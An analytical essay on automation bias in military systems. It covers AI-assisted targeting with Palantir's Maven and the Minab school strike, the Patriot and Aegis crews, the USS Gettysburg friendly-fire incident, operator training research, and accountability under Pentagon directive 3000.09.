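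They also needed to know where the claim came from because it was so unlikely. When real threats are rare, most alarms are false, as with missile alarms in a sky full of friendly aircraft. If one manifest in 100,000 listed nuclear components, for example, a chatbot that misidentified one ordinary manifest in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Other intelligence about this ship may have made the suspicion more plausible, but a commander could not judge that without knowing the claim's source.

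*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes the incident as an apparent textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but nobody has said publicly whether the analyst checked the sources or what those sources showed. An ambiguous manifest could also mislead a person working without a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

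The late check worked, but it is unclear whether a rule required it or someone happened to ask. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, and errors in less dramatic reports are less likely to be rechecked.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The analyst in the ship case apparently improvised with a general tool. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is a dedicated military platform for planning and coordinating operations, including choosing targets. It combines more than 150 kinds of data from satellites, drones, radars, intelligence reports and other sources, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that Maven contained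 Anthropic's language model Claude.

Maven is a decision-support system, because commanders formally decide what to strike. Its main attraction is speed. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that staff in past conflicts needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026, and more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. The opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

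### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range up to nearly 200. The mission concluded that the strike was American and that there were reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility when Bloomberg published its investigation in September, although unnamed officials said some Pentagon staff knew within hours.

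The most likely cause is outdated intelligence. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still classified it as a military site. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch. Anyone can buy these images, so this evidence does not depend on anonymous officials.

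The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an American analyst noticed the change and logged a remark about it in 2019, in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but no one updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. As with Hawley's warning about Patriot, the remark was on record for years, but the people in charge did not act on it.

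Some staff at Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had also misunderstood the software. Officials told Bloomberg that these staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often develop understandings that differ from the contract.

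Bloomberg could not find out why staff had this expectation, but it is easy to form. Combining sources and checking them against one another are separate functions. Software that merges 150 kinds of data into one coherent picture seems to do both, and the display does not show whether it checks them. Norman's refrigerator misled him in a similar way, because its two controls suggested two cooling systems.

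Some Palantir employees work at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running, and they might have corrected the mistake. Putting a company's staff beside users, as Kessel Run did with its liaison officers, does not help if neither side realises there is a misunderstanding.

The procedure for checking targets may have made matters worse. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) described the usual practice, citing military experts. People review the targets in the last day or two before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. The automated comparison therefore runs only if a person becomes suspicious first. If reviewers were relying on Maven to flag problems, nobody was looking for changes. Patriot's developers and crews had made a similar mistake when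 each assumed that the other would deal with misclassified tracks.

### Maven's part in the strike

Officials have not confirmed whether Maven nominated the school as a target. People involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven with its wrong classification, along with other potential targets, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had built target lists over many years and thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error.

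The two accounts are compatible. "Nominating" a target can mean discovering a new one or moving a known one up the list, and the evidence suggests at most that Maven did the latter. People had wrongly classified the site as military long before, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven then gave it a high priority.

Albergotti also argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but a person could have done the same search. The military already had Maven, and apparently nobody had set it up to do this. AI's ability to detect an outdated record matters less than whether someone has instructed it to do so and told the users what it covers.

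Several people reviewed the target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's finding that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout the process. Reviewers who consult the same wrong record tend to make the same mistake, so adding more of them helps much less than it would if they judged independently. Five independent reviewers, each with an even chance of catching an error, would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. Shared error may also have made the agreement between two Patriot batteries before the F/A-18 shootdown misleading.

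The site did not get a more independent check from Central Command's team for reducing harm to civilians, which had shrunk from ten people to one. At ten minutes per target, ten people could have checked 1,000 targets in just over two eight-hour shifts, while one person would have needed about 21. A full assessment takes much longer, and officials are unsure whether even that would have raised questions. But ten minutes might have been enough for an internet search, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

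Commanders can also order a step called target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used the step.

The Pentagon's findings could settle some of these questions. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted it in April, but the Pentagon had not released the results as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). So far, the evidence for outdated data is strong, the evidence that some staff relied too much on Maven comes from unnamed investigators, and the software's exact contribution is unknown.

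### Changes after the strike

Palantir has since given Maven some of the functions that staff wrongly believed it already had. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the software now re-examines the intelligence behind a target, checks for reasons to disqualify it and flags inconsistencies. The person said these checks had already caught some anomalies.

Bloomberg reported further changes on 22 September. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises them as tighter targeting procedures and wider use of AI to verify intelligence. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary that relies on the news agency RIA Novosti for Bloomberg's report, says that Central Command made dozens of adjustments to Maven and added open sources of data on where civilians are. It also says that some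 defence officials and experts privately consider the chance of a similar strike still high.

Adding open data is probably the more valuable change. A program that rereads the same database can find contradictions within it, but cannot detect that a consistent record is out of date. A public map or business listing can reveal a school that the military's records omit.

The new function may also encourage staff to stop looking for errors themselves. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are misclassified and that careful reviewers would catch 5 of them, leaving 5. If the software flags 8 of the errors, and the reviewers confirm all 8 but check nothing else, 2 remain. If it flags only 3, 7 remain. Staff therefore need to know how many known errors the software catches in a test and which kinds it misses, not only that it finds "some anomalies".

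The Pentagon is also using AI for work that specialists in civilian harm used to do. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine, and personnel now use Maven and another tool, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment. A defence official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* called Maven a "better layer of protection".

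If Maven both recommends a target and assesses the risk to civilians there, one missing record can make both the recommendation and the assessment wrong. Nine people can't check as many sites as software can, but a small team with its own sources might catch some errors that Maven would repeat, even if it catches fewer overall.

### Human approval

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Supporters of targeting software often point out that people make the final decision, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. He added that a single design flaw can cause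 many errors because software now does so much of the work of combining that intelligence.

According to Keating, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the decisions of Lavender, an Israeli system, early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli army has denied using AI to identify suspected militants and has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If +972's account is correct, human approval did little to reduce Lavender's errors.

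### The case for rapid adoption

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026, about seven weeks before the war. The strategy's aims include removing bureaucratic barriers and giving all staff access to leading American models for work at every classification level, according to a memo quoted by Hindustan Times. Officials argue that faster decisions will give the United States an advantage over its enemies, and they fear falling behind China.

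Military commanders already report practical benefits from AI. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told lawmakers that AI had quickly lowered the classification of secret intelligence during the Iran war so that drone operators could use it (National Herald, *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*). In August Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said that AI-assisted intelligence had enabled missions that would have been impossible years ago (Defense One, 2026). These claims come from the services themselves, without published measurements, but language models can plausibly speed up sorting and sharing information.

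Wide access could also narrow the knowledge gap. If developers cannot predict everything a model will do, many users trying it on their own work will discover strengths and faults that developers would not find in a laboratory. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes an early trial of this kind, in which Marines of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit tested generative AI for sorting foreign intelligence during exercises across the Pacific. Exercises give users a chance to learn about a tool's errors before anyone's life depends on its answers.

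However, what one user discovers helps others only if somebody collects it and passes it on. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying their output. An analyst in Hawaii might learn that a chatbot misreads cargo manifests while an analyst in Tampa keeps trusting it. The strategy's emphasis on removing barriers speeds up the experiments, but it may also remove the procedures the Pentagon would use to learn from them.

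Speed is also worth less if it does not serve the purpose of the war. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war continued into November. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the pace and scale of strikes for victory.

### Doubts among commanders and developers

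Some of the most cautious statements about military AI come from officers who use it. At a conference in May, Bradley said troops "have to be very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force. He expects it to help identify targets, but said people need confidence that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend", according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026). An analyst at his command reportedly wrote the false report on the Chinese ship, though it is unclear whether Bradley had that report in mind. In August he told another audience that his staff's "hijinks" with AI had plagued him, and warned that adversaries with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

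Bradley's second warning suggests that overreliance can cause a harm that accident reports rarely record. Officers who learn that polished reports may contain inventions may begin to doubt accurate ones as well. To calibrate their trust, they need some way to tell which reports are reliable, such as a note on each one naming the tool the analyst used, the task it was used for, and the person who checked the sources.

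Anthropic, the developer of Claude, objected to the model's use in fully autonomous weapons and in AI-assisted surveillance, while Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon should be free to use AI for any lawful military purpose. The Pentagon ended a $200 million contract with Anthropic and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute is partly about ethics and law, and partly about who is entitled to judge whether a model is reliable enough for a task. Anthropic knows more about how the model fails in tests, but the armed forces know more about the missions, many of which they cannot describe to a supplier.

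Larry Lewis, who formerly advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, puts more responsibility on the buyer. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that copies current procedures will produce the same errors faster. He added that armed forces seldom request features that would help prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not provide them. Jaffe's supervisor at RCA had given much the same reason for leaving the altitude indicator off the Aegis displays. Palantir added its check for outdated intelligence within months of the strike, so the technical obstacles were probably modest. Before the strike, some staff who might have asked for such a check believed they already had one.

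## What training and organisation can correct

Central Command's staff could have learned in a short briefing that Maven did not check its own intelligence data. Armed forces can change courses and procedures without waiting for a contractor to rewrite software, so better training is a natural first response to an accident. Comparing two American services that operate similar weapons differently gives some evidence of how much training can achieve.

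### Patriot and Aegis crews

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, November 2024) compares how the Army manages Patriot with how the Navy manages Aegis. Both systems can fire without human input. An Aegis crew controls the automation by switching on "doctrines", sets of rules in the computer.

| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
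|---|---|---|
| Identification by hand | The crew judges each track by its position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions | The same |
| Automatic identification | Three doctrines that the crew can switch on separately: one sends IFF queries within a chosen area, one assigns identities and one removes false tracks | One mode that assigns identities |
| Firing with approval | The system picks out threats and the crew engages them | The same |
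| Firing without approval | The system engages threats that meet set conditions unless someone stops it | The same |

The services differed mainly in how they told crews to use these functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified officers and sailors help identify each track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 also warned that IFF equipment might not be working properly. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices favoured decisions by the machine, while the Navy's favoured decisions by people. They infer that an organisation's doctrine, training and certification can create automation bias or help prevent it, although they say little about how either service certifies its crews.

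The comparison is suggestive, but Aegis and Patriot differ in more than policy. Aegis lets a crew automate identification one piece at a time. A cruiser also has a roomful of people to consult, while a Patriot control station has three. Kahn and colleagues don't estimate how often each system operated near friendly aircraft, so the number of accidents is weak evidence of which approach is safer. They add that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrong identification.

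The paper does not claim that the Navy's approach prevents accidents, and it cites the Vincennes as a case where that approach failed. A month after the paper was published, another Aegis cruiser fired on friendly forces.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from missiles and drones launched by Yemen's Houthis. Her crew mistook American F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at two of them. One missile hit its target just after the jet's crew ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which summarises the Navy's redacted investigation.

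The ship's IFF had been failing on and off during the deployment, and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. They saw unknown contacts on their screens. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed distractions and the "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Observers on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

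Gettysburg was defending the carrier's strike group, but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days and did not take part in planning that day's attack on Houthi targets. A strike group official told investigators he would have liked more than two days of group training at sea, because the group had no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. For almost five minutes after the firing began, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop.

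Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). This criticism casts doubt on the idea that the Navy had trained its crews to put human judgement first. The captain did decide to fire, but he used information from faulty equipment, and requiring a human to decide cannot protect a crew that does not know which instrument has failed.

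Knowing in general that IFF can fail does not help if the procedure still treats a contact that does not reply as hostile. The 1991 manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF may not be working, then tells crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at such a contact. If there is too little time, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." There is no evidence that this passage guided the Gettysburg's crew 33 years later, but a crew that followed it that night could have fired on the same jets.

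A proper handover between watches or more time with the carrier might have prevented the shootdown, so Kahn and colleagues are right that a service's choices affect how its crews use automation. The case gives less support to the idea that favouring human decisions is itself a safeguard.

Some naval officers think the Navy favours human judgement too much. In *Trust in the Machine*, written at the Naval War College, Montgomery (2019), a Navy commander, imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea with less than five seconds to stop a salvo of supersonic missiles. Its crew has set Aegis to require permission before firing, and the ship is hit. She argues that peacetime training teaches sailors to trust human judgement over the machine, while in war they may have to trust the machine to survive. Her scenario is fictional, but real captains face the same problem. The Gettysburg's captain would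 have faced severe criticism if he had held fire and the contacts had been missiles. Crews need to learn when to trust which parts of a system, and they cannot learn that from either service's general preference.

### Training for judgement

Drill works well for tasks with a fixed order, such as setting up a launcher, because an instructor can check every step against a standard. In an air battle, operators instead choose their next action from what they see, and more than one course of action may be right. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that a trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle.

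One recommendation is to teach crews through scenarios that force particular decisions. A scenario might recreate the Tornado shootdown and make the crew decide whether to question the system's label for the aircraft. An experienced operator then explains why the decision was right or wrong. Crews learn less from just playing through a simulated battle, because nobody corrects their reasoning.

Trainees also need to make mistakes. The Army's usual "crawl, walk, run" method often protects them from failure, so they can become very good at routines and conclude that they are ready for combat. Even difficult scenarios become less useful when repeated. Hawley and colleagues estimate that the same trainees recognise a scenario and start to game it after about three uses. Crews may also come to treat a surprise added to the course as one more known fault, although instructors meant it to prepare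 them for faults nobody has seen.

The Army can teach crews when to doubt the automation only if developers and testers have run the system outside the conditions in which it works well and reported the results honestly. Hawley and colleagues are not sure that even well-prepared operators could then adjust their trust from one situation to the next.

Patriot soldiers still wanted more of this knowledge in the late 2010s. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works scored highest, averaging 6.9 out of 8, while automation bias averaged 3.0.

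Most of the soldiers said that their training had stressed the dangers of automation bias so much that they would not simply accept the system's firing recommendations. The lessons of 2003 may have had an effect. But people who rely too much on a machine do not always realise it. The warrant officers who specialise in the system were also more worried about automation bias than the other soldiers, though the groups were too small for a statistical comparison.

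The soldiers had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. Drzymala and colleagues recommend teaching operators why the system does something as well as which settings to change. They also want evaluators to measure supervisory skills separately from the result of a battle. This is sensible, because a crew can accept the system's label without checking it and still destroy the right target.

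### Practising with failures

Telling trainees that a machine can fail takes almost no effort, but letting them experience its failures may work better. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but they also had two smaller tasks to do.

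Bahner and colleagues told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly on ten faults for half of them and missed two of the ten for the others. In the test, it handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. It missed another fault later and misdiagnosed the last one.

| Error in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had met missed alarms |
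|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experiencing missed alarms in training sharply reduced students' omission errors at the first failure. These students also checked the readings more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. But they were no better at resisting a wrong diagnosis from the aid, because the training had given them no reason to doubt its diagnoses.

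An earlier experiment from the same group found the reverse pattern. Students who encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not seem to monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues credit the training with increasing checking, but not with reducing commission errors. In the later experiment, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so despite having looked at all the readings they needed to reject it.

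This suggests that an air-defence course should have crews practise each kind of failure separately. A crew that has learned to question false missile tracks may still fail to notice a missile that the system never reports, or an IFF set that has stopped working. The students who had only been warned improved greatly after missing one fault during the test. They learned as much from it as the others had from failures in training, but on a warship the first missed fault may kill someone.

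The experiment was small. It tested the students immediately after training, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts for months. The aid also failed far more often than a weapon system should. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiment is consistent with that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, since almost a fifth of the best-prepared students still overlooked each fault that the aid missed. Military trainers would also need to count how often practice with failures makes crews reject correct warnings.

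### Short courses, rotation and new software

Good training of this kind takes time. Hawley and colleagues estimate that entry-level expertise in a demanding job takes at least 5,000 hours or so, which is two years of full-time practice. In 2006 an American officer could qualify to run a Patriot control station after about eight months, including four months of learning on the job. Enlisted operators needed about nine months and spent more than half their initial course on maintenance.

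Israel, which also used Patriot, had much stricter rules for its officers. They first qualified and served as enlisted operators, then took officer courses and spent another year in a unit before they could command a crew on alert. This took at least 31 months. Qualified crew members had to pass regular practical examinations, and anyone who failed automatically came off alert duty. Civilian air traffic controllers in the United States needed 28 to 40 months to qualify for a comparable job.

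Hawley and colleagues do not claim that Israel had found the right course length or compare the two countries' error rates. The examinations may be the more useful part of the Israeli system, because a practical examination tests whether people who have taken a long course can still use the equipment.

Frequent job changes waste part of this investment. The operators Drzymala and colleagues interviewed had an average of 2.9 years of Patriot experience, compared with 13 for the trainers. A unit may therefore depend on a few experts to explain how the system behaves, and lose much of that knowledge when they leave. Longer postings would help, but they would delay the broader experience that armed forces expect of officers seeking promotion.

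Bainbridge explained that skills decay even when people stay in the job. Vigilance is especially hard to train. Patriot operators usually work 12 to 24 hours at a time on deployment, but seldom do so in training at home. To reproduce those conditions, an instructor would have to keep a crew at its screens through many uneventful hours before introducing a problem, which would take time and equipment that other crews need.

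Software can also change faster than the courses that teach people to use it. Several soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that they needed to study faster and remember more because there was so much to read to stay up to date. Tesla's customers have a similar problem. When the company recalled two million cars in 2023 over its driver-assistance system, it sent the cars new software with more controls and alerts. According to Kahn and colleagues, drivers received a text summary, which they could choose not to read, but no training or certification.

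An armed force can require crews to requalify before using new software, which Tesla did not do. This would work for one large release a year but not for small changes every week. Someone who understands both the software and the crew's job would have to decide which changes need training. A new menu colour may need none, while a small adjustment to the criteria for identifying missiles may need a good deal.

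The pace of software changes may increase further. The Pentagon's procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If AI lets programmers write and release changes more quickly, course and manual writers will have less time to understand each change.

A separate organisation could protect expertise from some of these pressures. Hawley and colleagues note that nuclear submarine crews and air traffic controllers developed subcultures that put reliable operations ahead of their parent organisations' usual practices. In October 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners have set deadlines for defining it. The command might keep specialists in related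 jobs for longer, but it would do little for operators' knowledge if they still rotated out as quickly as Patriot crews do.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy already requires much of what these researchers recommend, at least for weapons with autonomous functions. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets rules for developing and using these weapons. It calls for adequate training, procedures and doctrine to help operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations of the system's autonomy in realistic operational conditions" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, 2026). The military must review the training, procedures and doctrine periodically. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators" so that they can make informed decisions.

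If the Army had followed such a rule before 2003, it would have had to teach Patriot crews about the misclassifications that testers had found. But the rule's wording is loose. Training can be available without producing skilled crews, and "readily understandable to trained operators" makes the standard for a display depend on the training. If a crew misreads a screen, the developer can say that the training was inadequate, and the trainer can say that the screen was confusing. A test with ordinary crews and a required level of performance would make it harder for either to avoid the problem.

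The directive may also leave out software that influences a strike without firing anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that programs which combine intelligence, select targets and decide when to strike should themselves count as weapon systems, which would require a new definition. Without one, a developer might have to meet the directive's standards for a drone but not for the software that recommends the drone's target.

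The 2023 text may already have been replaced, or may be soon. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that a hurried revision could weaken testing and limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Yearly reviews could also be useful, since a directive left unchanged for a decade will not keep up with the technology. The revision's effect depends on whether the new text keeps the requirements for training and interfaces.

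Targeting doctrine is changing in a way that makes those requirements more important. A version approved in April 2026 says that humans currently initiate actions, and envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even so, AI that initiates actions would put more people in supervisory roles like those of Patriot crews.

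### Who answers for an accident

The Navy's investigation held the Gettysburg's captain responsible for the shootdown and judged his decision to fire unreasonable and imprudent given everything he could have known. It also found that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the strike group. This unusual admission extends responsibility well beyond the people in the control room.

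The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (crew members challenging a mistake) and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention the faulty IFF or the ship's software. Yet Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the service had spent more than $55 million on correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the incident. One of them called the contractors' speed in fixing the software "very impressive", but did not explain how long the faults had existed or whether anyone had told the crews about them.

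There is still a good case for holding operators responsible. They have the last chance to prevent a wrongful attack, and someone has to be answerable for the use of force. American policy requires commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). If a software fault were always an excuse, a captain would have less reason to ask whether the equipment was working.

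Commanders also know things that designers cannot. An engineer could not have told the Gettysburg's captain which aircraft were due back that night, or that his IFF had failed earlier in the week. The investigators concluded that he had been able to understand and reduce the problems with the equipment and the crew's proficiency. Accountability also matters to the people a mistake endangers. The F/A-18 aircrew were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent another incident, and as a result details of what had happened to them reached social media.

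This argument is strongest where the operator had the relevant information or could easily have obtained it. It is much weaker for the sailors who came on watch without being told that the IFF was faulty, and for the Patriot crews of 2003, whose training had left out the system's known errors. Kahn and colleagues recount an extreme civilian example of the danger, in which Britain's Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over the people who used it and 736 local postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted.

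Blaming the crew can also leave the cause in place. A new captain who inherits the same IFF fault and handover procedure may make the same mistake. Fear of punishment may discourage sailors from reporting near misses, which are often the least harmful way for developers to learn about a fault. The Gettysburg's crew had not properly reported its equipment failures up the chain of command, although the public accounts give no reason.

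Even the consequences for the captain are unclear. He left the ship in January 2025. Some reports describe him as having been relieved of his post, but navies also use "relieved" for a routine handover, and the Washington Times says he had completed a standard two-year tour. The Navy removed names and punishments from the published report. A senior officer said the Navy had held all the operators involved accountable, but that he felt no obligation to publish the results.

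The Navy may have good reasons to protect individuals' privacy, but those reasons do not apply to the history of the software. An investigation could establish when engineers first learned of each fault, whether they warned the fleet, and who decided that a repair could wait. Investigators could then hold to account a captain who ignored a warning or a programme office that never sent one.
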